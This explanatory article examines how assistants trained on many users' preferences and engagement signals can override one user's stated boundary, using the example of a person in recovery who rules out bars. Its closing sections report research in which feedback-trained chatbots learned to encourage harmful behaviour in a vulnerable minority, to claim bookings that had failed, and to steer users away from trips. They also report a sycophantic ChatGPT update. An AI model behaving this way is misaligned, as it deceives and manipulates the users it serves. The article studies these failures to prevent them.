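# When population-level preference learning overrides an individual user's stated boundaries

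## What a stated boundary is and how assistants learn from other users

A personalized assistant is software that fits its answers and actions to one person when it does things like plan a trip, pick a restaurant or order groceries. It relies partly on what that person has said and done, and partly on what many other people have clicked, rated or accepted. Population-level preference learning means using many people's choices to estimate what one user wants. The two sources usually agree, but they conflict most sharply when a user has explicitly ruled out something that most people like.

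Suppose a user in recovery from alcohol addiction tells an assistant "never suggest bars or drinks", though most other users welcome such suggestions. Some weeks later, the user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, includes a plan that the model wrote for such a trip without any information about the traveller. Although the request didn't mention drinking, the plan offers cocktails around Club Street as one of two options for the second evening, recommends a neighbourhood partly for its cocktail bars, and lists a cocktail bar as something to consider booking ahead. The plan would suit most travellers, but it would break the one rule that the user in recovery gave.

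How much harm a stray suggestion does is uncertain. Langley, Leonardi-Bee and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of alcohol marketing*, reviewed eleven studies and found that people in recovery perceive alcohol marketing as a trigger. Only one small experiment, with young heavy drinkers, had measured actual drinking, and it found no apparent effect. Ghadami, Sreepada and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world alcohol cue exposure and drinking risk in alcohol use disorder*, questioned 129 people by phone several times a day. When participants had recently come across alcohol or a place serving it, their odds of drinking at that moment were about 16 times as high in one group and 29 times as high in the other. But none of them were seeking treatment, people who already intend to drink go to places that serve alcohol, and a line in an itinerary is a much weaker cue than a bar. Despite this uncertainty,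 a user may rule out bars without first proving that bars are dangerous to them.

### Preference, boundary and permission

A stated boundary is a limit that the user has explicitly put on what the assistant may suggest, ask, remember or do. It differs from a preference, which ranks options and can be outweighed. If the user merely disliked bars, a rooftop bar with the best view in the city, two minutes from the hotel, where three friends are meeting, could still rank first, and the assistant would be right to suggest it. A boundary against bars excludes it before any ranking starts, however good the view is.

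A boundary should not be treated as a very strong dislike, because people also set boundaries around things they want. A user in recovery may not dislike alcohol at all, and the limit exists because they still want to drink. *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, credits users with both "appetites and self-protective constraints". If this user taps on a cocktail menu at eleven at night, the tap is decent evidence that they want a drink, but not that their limit has lapsed. Software that stores the limit as a dislike will weigh the tap against it, and enough taps will override what the user said. The software should update its estimate of the user's preferences as evidence comes in, but keep the boundary in place until the user changes it.

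Permission, meaning how far the assistant may go without asking, is also different from preference. A user may love a noodle restaurant and still not want the assistant to book a table there, let alone pay a deposit. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) studied this gap in shopping agents. In practice, the two are easily confused. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes how a preference for fast checkout, built up over many exchanges, can come to be treated as permission to skip confirmation on a purchase.

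An override is an act by the assistant that the user has not authorized and that breaks a boundary still in force. If the user writes "book my sister's birthday at the wine bar on Friday", making the booking is not an override, but suggesting the same wine bar unprompted would be.

Current products do not make these distinctions clearly. OpenAI classes both "don't bring up Stan again" and "I'm vegetarian" as preferences. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the button marked "Don't mention this again" only reduces future references to an item. Google lets signed-in users limit advertisements on five sensitive topics, including alcohol, all of which are allowed by default. Limiting alcohol ads does not block an airline advertisement in which someone drinks champagne, because Google does not class it as an alcohol ad. That is reasonable for a person who finds beer commercials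 tiresome, but someone in recovery may have meant more. Their own request can also be unclear, since "never suggest bars" does not specify whether a hotel with a bar in the lobby is acceptable.

### How other people's choices get into an assistant

Recommender systems are the older way to learn from other users. In a simple version, the data is a table with a row for each user, a column for each venue, and a mark wherever a user booked, rated or clicked. Nearly all the cells are blank. To fill one, the system finds users with similar marks and checks what they did with that venue. If the traveller has marked live jazz, late dinners and small hotels, and most people with the same marks went on to a whisky bar, the whisky bar gets a high predicted score. This is called collaborative filtering. Many systems compare users through embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned from the data that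 place each user at a point in a space. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes the same arrangement for language models, with users of similar tastes in nearby regions.

A new user's row is almost empty, so the prediction is pulled toward the average of all other users, an effect called shrinkage. Such a table also has no way to record "never". It can record a refusal only as a low rating, and unlike a click, a refusal typed in chat enters the table only if someone has built a way to convert it.

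An assistant built on a large language model also learns from other people's judgments during training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators read a prompt and two candidate responses and pick the better one. Developers use these picks to train a second model, the reward model, to give responses scores that predict which ones annotators would choose. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

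Halpern and colleagues point out that the method usually treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy readings of a single truth. In Gârbacea's example, 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. Training on the average produces a direct model, which suits the 40% badly. The same could happen if annotators compared two Singapore itineraries, one with an evening at a cocktail bar and one without. If most chose the one with the bar, training would reward evening drinks.

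RLHF can still teach a model to respect stated boundaries. The reward model scores a response to a particular prompt, and that prompt can contain a whole conversation. An annotator who reads "never suggest bars or drinks" at the start will presumably give a cocktail itinerary a lower rating, and the reward model can learn to do the same. How well it learns this depends on how often such conversations appear in the data and whether the annotators noticed the instruction.

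Information about the individual user enters mainly at the last stage, when the deployed assistant gives the model notes about them along with the question. ChatGPT's first version of this, in April 2024, was a list of saved facts. A year later OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats, and the 2026 system uses such a process to write and update a summary of the user. Depending on plan and region, the material can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and the software selects what appears relevant to each response. Google's Gemini works similarly with mail and photos. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that one user's data is often orders of magnitude larger than the million tokens (word fragments) the model can take in at once, so another component has to choose what to include.

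So the sentence about bars reaches the model only if the software stored it, kept it through later rewrites of the summary, and picked it out as relevant to a question about Singapore. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises users to put anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind into saved memories, because ChatGPT does not retain every detail of past chats. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the score on OpenAI's own test of whether ChatGPT takes personal preferences into account rose from 31.4% for the 2024 system to 71.3% for the new one, a large gain that still falls far short of what the user in recovery asked for.

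### Four routes to the same cocktail bar

Suppose the Singapore plan arrives with a cocktail bar in it. At least four different things may have gone wrong.

Other users' data may have outweighed this user's. In *PrefMoE*, Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer (2026) trained image-and-text models jointly on many users' data and found that answers drifted toward whatever most users liked. In their illustration, the models predict yoga for people who prefer something else. They call this group preference collapse, and they count an answer only if it falls outside what the target user accepts and also shifts toward a more popular choice. In one model with conventional fine-tuning and no earlier dialogue, the collapse rate was 34.25%. The drift persisted even when the prompt spelled out the user's preferences. The experiment tested only preferences, though, and no user in it had told the model never to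 do something.

The assistant may also have had the instruction and failed to apply it. Venkatachary lists overlooked corrections among Gemini's known faults, as when a user says "I don't usually eat steak" and Gemini suggests a steakhouse a week later. Other users' preferences need not be the cause. The software may not have retrieved the note, or the model may have had it in the prompt and suggested a steakhouse anyway.

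The user's own past may also be the cause. Someone in recovery may have years of bar receipts in their mail and photographs of nights out, all accurate but from before their recovery. Google calls excessive reliance on such inferences "tunnel vision", and Venkatachary gives the example of a coffee lover whose trip to Australia becomes a tour of coffee shops. In the same document, Google acknowledges that Gemini can miss a major life change, or take a gift bought for a brother as a sign of the buyer's own taste. Memory can affect an answer even when it is irrelevant to the question. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports a test in which a stored note about a user's lively parties made words like "reunion" much more probable in a reply about a moody cat. Without the note, those words had almost no chance of appearing. The test does not show whether a note that says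 "never suggest bars" would similarly raise the odds of the word "bar".

Finally, someone may profit from the suggestion. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) identifies a conflict of interest wherever user engagement and user welfare diverge, even if no harm results. The influence need not look like an advertisement. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a shopping assistant that asks about the one attribute on which a sponsored product excels. Even if the user answers truthfully and the assistant follows the evidence it has, it can recommend the worse option for that user. Similarly, an assistant that earns a commission from a rooftop bar could steer the traveller there by asking whether they enjoy a view.

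Evidence is mixed on how hard commercial influence is to remove. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in twelve language models and found that a thirty-token instruction from the user removed the effect in all of them, except when the sponsored product was harmful. An alcohol promotion aimed at someone in recovery arguably falls under that exception. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that advertisements run on separate systems and do not influence answers, although memories can be used to choose advertisements when the user has personalization switched on. Alcohol was among the categories that OpenAI restricted or disallowed when advertising began.

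These failures look identical to the user, but their remedies have little in common. Rebalancing the training data doesn't help when the software never retrieved a note, nor does better retrieval address the influence of a commission.

It is also unclear from much of the evidence which cause is responsible. Lyu and colleagues attribute the collapse they report to both minority preferences that training suppressed and preferences that the model had available but used unreliably. The steakhouse suggestion could come from a missed instruction, the popularity of steakhouses, or the user's own history, since a person who has to mention not usually eating steak may well have a few steak dinners on record. OpenAI's Singapore sample is slightly easier to interpret, because a plan written without memory cannot come from the traveller's history, but the cocktails might reflect either annotators' tastes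 or the travel guides in the model's training text. Users can't settle the question by checking the sources ChatGPT lists for a personalized reply, because the list may not show every factor that shaped the reply.

### Why assistants learn from other people at all

An assistant that relied only on the user's own words would have to ask about budget, pace, food, heat and bedtime before it could propose a single afternoon. It can guess most of these preferences reasonably well from other people's choices. The same Singapore plan that recommends cocktails also moves outdoor walks to the early morning or evening because of the July heat, which is a sensible default for a traveller the assistant knows nothing about.

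An assistant that confirms everything makes the user oversee every transaction again, as Shimizu and colleagues note. Asking more often does not reliably protect users better, either. In the study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who wrote rules for an agent chose "ask me" for most of them, then approved many actions outside their original requests.

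These are reasons to use other people's data where the user has said nothing, but this user has already set a limit on bars and drinks. Other people's data can still help. Google picked its five sensitive topics from research into what people find sensitive, so other people's discomfort is part of the reason the menu has an alcohol switch. And an assistant that had learned from others who ruled out alcohol might correctly infer that the limit covers a brewery tour, which the user in recovery didn't think to mention.

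## How other users' data can outweigh one refusal

The arithmetic by which other users' choices put the cocktail bar into the itinerary is simple enough to do on paper. A developer who works through it also learns which numbers to look up in their own system.

### A reward model fitted to everyone

A reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the scores r(a) and r(b) of two responses into the probability that a person picks the first:

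P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The probability that an annotator picks one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% for a response that scores 1 unit higher, and above 99% for one that scores 5 units higher. Developers fit the model by searching for the scores that make the annotators' recorded picks most probable.

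The formula gives each response one score, regardless of who is choosing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as whether the person is in recovery. They prove that when there is hidden context, fitting the formula ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the probability that a random user prefers it to a random alternative. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score.

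Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, a response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, must equal its observed win rate, because otherwise moving its score up or down would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the responses rank in the same order by score as by observed win rate.

Suppose 90% of users rank a cocktail bar first for an evening out, a river walk second and a night market last, while the other 10% put the walk first, the market second and the bar last. The bar wins 90% of its comparisons, so its Borda count is 90%. The walk beats the bar only 10% of the time but always beats the market, so its count is 55%, and the model ranks the bar first. If only 60% of users favoured the bar, its count would be 60% against 70% for the walk, and the model would rank the walk first even though most people prefer the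 bar. Borda count penalizes options that many people put last, which gives a minority some protection, but in this example that protection ends once the majority passes two thirds.

The strength of the minority's objection has little effect on the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count is its average percentile across users' rankings. Someone who finds bars a little dull and someone who finds them dangerous may both rank the bar last, and their rankings then count equally against it. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot learns mostly from well-off students, who have no use for information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. It therefore mentions the grant less often, although the few who need it lose far more than the others gain.

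Users in that theory always pick what they prefer. Real people are less consistent, so suppose instead that each user follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own scores. Let 90% of users favour a plan with a bar by 1 unit and 10% oppose it by 5. The first group picks it 73.1% of the time and the second 0.7% of the time, so the pooled preference is

0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.007 ≈ 0.66

or about 66%. The average utility also favours the bar, at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4. Now let the opposition grow from 5 units to 12. The average utility turns negative, at −0.3, but the pooled preference only slips from 65.86% to 65.80%. The people who oppose the bar were already rejecting it more than 99 times in 100, and they have no way to reject it harder.

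Collecting more comparisons does not solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Asking people to rate how much they mind would help recover the average, but whether a user's boundary is respected should not depend on the average. If the opposition is 5 units, the average still favours the bar, so a user who has ruled bars out would be offered one anyway.

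*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) shows that as the majority grows, the pooled preference moves further from the minority's true preference. In the example above, a majority of 99% raises the pooled preference to 72%, while the remaining 1% still want the bar less than one time in a hundred.

Later training can magnify the error. In the idealized case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(β × gap), where gap is the difference in reward and β is how hard the developer pushes toward high scores. The 66% preference corresponds to a gap of about 0.66. If the language model was equally likely to include or omit the bar before this training, it includes it afterward 66% of the time when β is 1 and 96% when β is 5. Many developers also replace split votes with the majority's answer before fitting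 any model, which removes the dissenting 10% from the data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a model that assigns each response a range of possible scores. A wide range signals that people disagree for reasons not recorded in the data. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. When they judged responses by the bottom 1% of the range, the model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 13.4% of prompts designed to elicit harm, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. The same method might flag evening drinks as contested, but it could not identify which users object, so a developer who relied on the worst-case score would stop suggesting bars to everyone.

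A refusal in the prompt is part of the model's input, not hidden context, so a developer should also check whether the comparison data include conversations with such refusals and which responses the annotators chose in them.

### One refusal against a population average

A model that keeps a separate estimate for each user avoids this averaging, but it still needs a starting point before that user has said much. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that is trained on the simulated daily routines of 1,000 invented people, then adjusted to each real user from simple feedback. This head start matters because users may abandon an assistant that interrupts at bad times in its first week, and the 34 people who tried this one reported more trust and comfort as it adapted. But one of the five kinds of preference it learns is how much control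 the user keeps, so a rule such as "Always ask before purchases over $50" goes through the same learning process as a taste for short answers.

To see how standard statistics treat a refusal in such a process, let θ be how much a user values bar suggestions. Suppose θ is normally distributed across the population with mean +1 and variance 0.25, so most people like bar suggestions. Each reaction from the user equals θ plus random noise with variance 1, and the software records a refusal as −1.

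Bayes' rule multiplies the population's bell curve by one more bell curve for each refusal. The product is again a bell curve, and its centre is a weighted average of the population mean and the refusals. Each weight is one divided by the variance, so the population mean gets 1/0.25 = 4 and each refusal gets 1. After n refusals the estimate is

(4 × 1 + n × (−1)) / (4 + n) = (4 − n) / (4 + n)

The population therefore counts as much as four reactions from the user. The new curve has variance 1/(4 + n) and also gives the probability the model assigns to the user liking the suggestion at all.

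| Refusals | Estimated value | Probability that the user likes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | 98% |
| 1 | +0.60 | 91% |
| 2 | +0.33 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 5 | −0.11 | 37% |
| 10 | −0.43 | 5% |

After one refusal, the model still assigns a 91% probability that the user likes bar suggestions. The bar's estimated value turns negative only after five refusals. The bar may drop out of the itinerary sooner, because it only has to rank below the alternatives. For example, a night market with an estimated value of +0.5 would rank below the bar after one refusal and above it after two.

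This is sensible for ordinary tastes. A person who skips one bar may have been tired, and if the assumptions hold, no other estimate has a smaller expected squared error. But even if an estimate of +0.6 is fairly accurate for the user in recovery, it is no reason to suggest a bar.

Giving explicit refusals a larger penalty only raises the number of taps needed to cancel one. If the software records one refusal as −5, the estimate falls to −0.2, but two later taps on a cocktail menu, recorded as +1 each, raise it to +0.14.

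If the software instead treats the refusal as a constraint, one refusal is enough to rule out the bar, however the estimate of θ changes afterward. But if the software misreads "no bars tonight" as a permanent rule, the user has to correct it, because later evidence will not.

A developer can find out which of these their system does by tracing one refusal through it. If the system converts the refusal into a number, the developer can then work out how many reactions from that user the population average counts for, which is the noise variance divided by the variance between users.

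### When the model has no dimension for the limit

The calculation above gave bars their own number. Few systems can afford a separate number for every user and every kind of suggestion, so they describe each user with a short list of weights on features that all users share. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, write the score that user u gives to response y as

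r(u, y) = w₁φ₁(y) + w₂φ₂(y) + … + w_Kφ_K(y)

Each φ is a scoring function, learned from all users' data, for a trait such as brevity or formality. Only the weights w are specific to each user. Because there are few weights, a handful of the user's reactions is enough to start estimating them.

The drawback of shared features is that the system can represent only the differences between users that those features capture. Suppose the features are how lively a place is and what it costs. A cocktail bar and an alcohol-free jazz club that are equally lively and equally expensive then get the same score, whatever weights the system gives the user. If the user keeps refusing the bar, the system will treat this as a dislike of lively places and lower the jazz club's score by the same amount. More ratings can't separate the two places unless the system also learns a new feature.

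Lee and colleagues' version is stricter still, because the weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. A user's score is then a weighted average of the shared scoring functions. If all of these functions score the itinerary with the bar higher, that itinerary also gets the higher personalized score for every user.

Alcohol may well be missing from the features, because training favours whatever helps to predict many people's choices. Recommender systems also tend to favour common preferences. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (2023) finds that models with few dimensions can produce only a small fraction of the possible rankings and tend to make popular items even more popular. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses systems that fill the blanks in a table of ratings with the simplest pattern that fits. If a small group likes things that few others have tried,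 that pattern can predict a rating of zero for all those things. For the user in recovery, the system could also overlook the alcohol-free places it should suggest instead of the bar.

More varied users can help the system find the right features. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) shows that this depends on whether the users' weights together cover every direction in the feature space that could change someone's best response. If they do, a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate has a bounded total error, however long it runs. If they do not, the worst-case error of any learner in a broad class keeps growing, at least logarithmically with the number of interactions. The variety of users therefore matters more than their number. A million users who are indifferent to alcohol reveal nothing about how to represent it, because none of their choices would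 change if the model got that feature wrong.

For this result, Kang assumes that the right set of shared features can express every user's tastes exactly, and that each user's best response beats the runner-up by a clear margin. If the features can't express a user's boundary, the first assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies. Limiting total error also doesn't protect anyone's first few conversations. Kang's main simulation ran for 400,000 rounds with only ten users, and most of its errors came at the start, when a new user is finding out whether the assistant listens.

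A model designed to account for individual differences can also fail to do so. Variational preference learning (VPL, 2024) compresses a user's past comparisons into a short code and gives that code to the reward model. Training penalizes codes that stray from a common distribution, which also pulls them toward the average. Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the codes can become the same for everyone, because the reward model predicts well enough from the prompt and the responses alone. On a dataset with four types of simulated user, this happened at every penalty strength they tried, and the personalized model was no more accurate than a pooled one.

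Their diagnostic is easy to copy because it only requires reversing every choice a user has made and checking whether the code changes. In a collapsed model the code stays the same, so a user who accepts every bar gets the same code as one who refuses every bar. Kim and Kim's remedy builds this test into training by rewarding the model when reversed choices produce a mirrored code.

### How far personalization helps

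Training a separate reward model for each user might help if averaging over users causes the problem, but test results conflict, even on the same data. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that a pooled model beat all seven personalized models they tested on PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences. Lee and colleagues' method narrowly beat a pooled model on PRISM. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) separated users with common tastes from users with rare ones and found a much larger gain for those with rare tastes. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which of two responses a user preferred.

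| Test | Pooled model | Best personalized model |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, in Rezk and colleagues | 77.9% | 74.3% |
| PRISM, in Lee and colleagues | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Very diverse simulated users, in Lee and colleagues | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Four simulated user types, in Kim and Kim | 57.4% | 62.2% |
| Users with rare tastes, in Zhao and colleagues | 31.5% | 74.5% |

The two PRISM rows come from different base models and data splits, so comparisons are meaningful mainly within each row. Even those depend on the baseline, since a second pooled model that Rezk and colleagues tried reached only 62.1%. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) suggests that results vary because personalization can correct only what the pooled model gets wrong, and only to the extent that each person's choices are consistent, so it can help little where people mostly agree.

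The last row matters most for someone whose limit is unusual. The pooled model is right 31.5% of the time for these users, compared with 50% for random guessing, so it usually predicts the opposite of what they want. Personalization did not automatically fix this. VPL scored 30.9% for users with rare tastes and 77.2% for the rest. The model that reached 74.5% learned from a separate specialist model for each group of users, with hardly any change in accuracy for the majority. But the developers had to know during training which group each user belonged to. This could work for people who avoid alcohol, if someone labelled them as a group, but not for a person whose limit nobody else shares.

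Some methods do learn from very little data about a user. With a single past comparison per user, Lee and colleagues' model was 1.9 percentage points more accurate than its closest competitor on new PRISM users. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) tests a tutoring chatbot that learns from earlier students which of six teaching styles a new student is likely to want, then adapts over 24 questions. Compared with showing styles at random, the chatbot reduced avoidable loss by 44–48%. A language model simulated the students, and it agreed with two human judges about as often as the judges agreed with each other.

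The method must show a student two answers to every question and record which one they pick. This is acceptable in tutoring, because a student who dislikes proofs loses little by seeing one. But if a user has ruled out bars, suggesting one to find out whether they still mind would itself override their refusal.

Better prediction also doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, found that scores on their test tracked the quality of a model's answers more closely than scores on earlier tests, but Rezk and colleagues found only a weak link between prediction accuracy and answer quality on a summarization dataset. Three personalized methods that ranked 65–78% of pairs correctly on that dataset did worse than the unmodified language model when used to guide its word-by-word choices. In a separate test on writing titles for research papers,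 putting examples of the user's earlier choices in the prompt beat every learned reward when the language model had at least 3 billion parameters. That favours giving the model the user's own words over compressing them into weights, although no user in the test had stated a boundary.

None of these accuracy figures measures whether a model keeps a boundary, so a model can score well and still violate one every time. *When Personalization Meets Reality* counts people as minority users if the majority's vote predicts fewer than half of their choices. The user in recovery probably wouldn't qualify, since they may want the same hotels, walks and noodle shops as everyone else. If 5 of their 100 comparisons involve alcohol, a model that gets those 5 wrong and the rest right scores 95%, nearly the best result in the table, even though it favors alcohol every time. To detect this failure, a developer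 has to score those five comparisons separately.

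## Checking whether training feedback rewards pressure on users

The reward models in the last section learned mainly from people, or simulated people, who compared two answers. Companies also train on how people behave while using a product, including which replies they rate, how long they keep talking and whether they come back. This feedback is plentiful and almost free, but it comes from the same people the assistant may be pressuring. If a user rules out wine tastings and the assistant suggests one the next day, the user's reaction affects whether training makes such suggestions more common.

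### How a reaction becomes a training label

Chai is an app where people chat with AI characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company built training data from 50 million partial conversations without paying anyone to judge them. Software labeled each chatbot reply 1 or 0 according to what the user did next. In the simplest version, a reply got a 1 if the user sent another message and a 0 if the conversation ended. The team trained a small reward model to predict this label. The chatbot then drafted four replies for each turn, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

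Under this rule, "I told you to stop asking" counts as much as "tell me more", because both are further messages. A stricter version required two further messages, but a reply still gets a 1 if the user objects to it and then sends one more message. Another version gave a 1 to every reply that the user did not ask the chatbot to regenerate, so the last reply before a user closes the app in disgust also gets a 1.

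*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on a rarer signal, the heart-shaped Love reactions that users of its chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. All other replies counted as 0, whether the user was content, was annoyed or had left.

The table shows what each rule does to a reply that presses a user on something they have refused.

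| Signal | The user objects in the chat | The user leaves without a word |
|---|---|---|
| Any further message (Chai) | 1 | 0 |
| At least two further messages (Chai) | 1 if they send another message after the objection | 0 |
| No request to regenerate (Chai) | 1 unless they also ask for a new reply | 1 |
| Love reaction (Meta) | 0 | 0 |
| Thumbs up or down | No label unless they click | No label |

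A system that learns only from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings learns nothing from a user who leaves without rating. In a hypothetical example, 2,000 users have all told an assistant to stop suggesting wine tastings. The assistant suggests one to half of them anyway and respects the limit for the rest.

| Reaction | Suggests a tasting again | Respects the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | 40 | 15 |
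| Thumbs down | 20 | 15 |
| Stays without rating | 540 | 920 |
| Leaves without rating | 400 | 50 |

Among users who rated the reply, 67% approved of the repeated suggestion and 50% approved of the reply that respected the limit, so training on the ratings would favour the suggestion. If every departure counted as a thumbs down, approval would fall to 9% for the suggestion and 19% for the other reply, reversing the order. That is too harsh, since people also leave for unrelated reasons, but 350 more people left after the repeated suggestion, and the ratings don't include them.

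The loss grows if a company keeps retraining on whoever remains. Suppose 10% of users mind being asked again, half of those leave in each round, and everyone else stays. After four rounds, only 0.7% of the users who supply labels mind being asked again. A reward model fitted to those labels would accurately predict that hardly any remaining users mind.

Return visits would reveal these departures, but slowly. Measuring how many people come back after thirty days takes thirty days, and even then a company can't tell which of several hundred replies drove someone away. Companies therefore look for faster signals that correlate with return visits. At Meta, users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-down ratings went with 7% lower odds. This suggests that some unhappy users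 click before they leave, but the figures don't measure how many leave without clicking.

### What training on these signals produced

Chai tested its reward models in live A/B tests, in which software assigns users to different versions of a product at random. The largest gain in average conversation length was 70%. A thirty-day test compared three labels with a chatbot that had no reward model:

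| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In Chai's data, the closest thing to a refusal is a user's request to regenerate a response. Training a model to avoid these requests increased return visits twice as much as training it to keep people talking. The training label that lengthened conversations the most increased return visits the least. This gives a company a commercial reason to listen when users reject something. But these results are averages over all users, so the average could rise even as a small group with firm limits leaves.

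Chai's star ratings show how little dissatisfaction may reach the data. The app asked users to rate 5% of replies. Of the ratings it received, 84.3% were four stars, the maximum, and 1.6% were one star. Users may have been that happy, or the unhappy ones may have ignored the requests or already left.

Companies have continued to tune chatbots for engagement. In live tests of AI characters on Instagram, seven of eight new models raised engagement, with increases of up to 19.4% in depth of engagement. Each test lasted seven days, which is too short to show whether people tire of a chatbot over a month.

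Training at Meta made a chatbot say goodbye more often, which is almost the opposite of pressing users to stay. Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in how much weight the Love score carried alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, then tested each on at least a million prompts. The version with the most weight on Love received 28% more hearts, or about 280 extra hearts per million replies. It was also more cheerful and scored 16% lower on helpfulness. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye at every turn. Users often attach a heart to a closing message, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Both Love-trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

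A user who wants to be left alone might welcome this, but the benefit is accidental. Training made the chatbot do more of whatever tended to accompany a heart reaction, and on another product that could be inviting users every night to keep talking. Meta also found that the Love model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly when a chatbot declines a request. Respecting a user's own limit may also require an assistant to leave something out or explain why, so a builder should check whether the reward model penalizes that too.

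Such effects can get through a careful release process. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that had been trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's early assessment was that the ratings, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check.

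Internal tests and a small A/B test had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users who tried the model liked it. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday night staff were changing the model's instructions, and on Monday they began to restore the old version. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that one default personality can't capture every preference among 500 million weekly users.

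An assistant that overrides a boundary keeps pushing, while a sycophantic model gives in. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that training on user preferences generally rewards giving in, since a displeased user prefers the reply that ends the displeasure. They reason from how reward models work and do not measure the effect. If they are right, training on thumbs ratings should help a user who complains immediately, because dropping the subject is the easiest way to end the complaint. But it would help only until the complaint ends. Three weeks later, with no displeasure to resolve, a cheerful cocktail suggestion may again be the reply most likely to please.

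### When a model learns whom to press

An assistant can also get good average ratings while treating a few users badly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had language models play the users of a chatbot and rate its replies. They retrained the chatbot on the replies with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving. The chatbot, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had already been through safety training.

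In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as use drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Within a few training cycles, the chatbot learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement and the rest rewarded sound advice, the chatbot learned to use cues to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged the 2% and behaved properly with everyone else.

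In the previous section's averaging examples, a minority lost because the model could not distinguish its members from other users, but in this experiment the model's ability to distinguish them made things worse for them. A memory note saying that someone is in recovery would let the model make the same kind of distinction. If people with that note sometimes gave a thumbs up to a drink suggestion on a bad night, training could teach the assistant to suggest drinks specifically to people who had ruled them out.

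In another setting, the booking tool always failed. The simulated users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Williams and colleagues then removed from the training data any conversations that a second model judged harmful. The false claims stopped, but the chatbot more often steered users away from booking, which the second model was less likely to flag.

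Adding safety data did not solve the problem either. The therapy chatbot remained harmful even when safety data made up 75% of the training mix, although its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity improved. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the trained chatbot's scores on those tests were indistinguishable from the original's.

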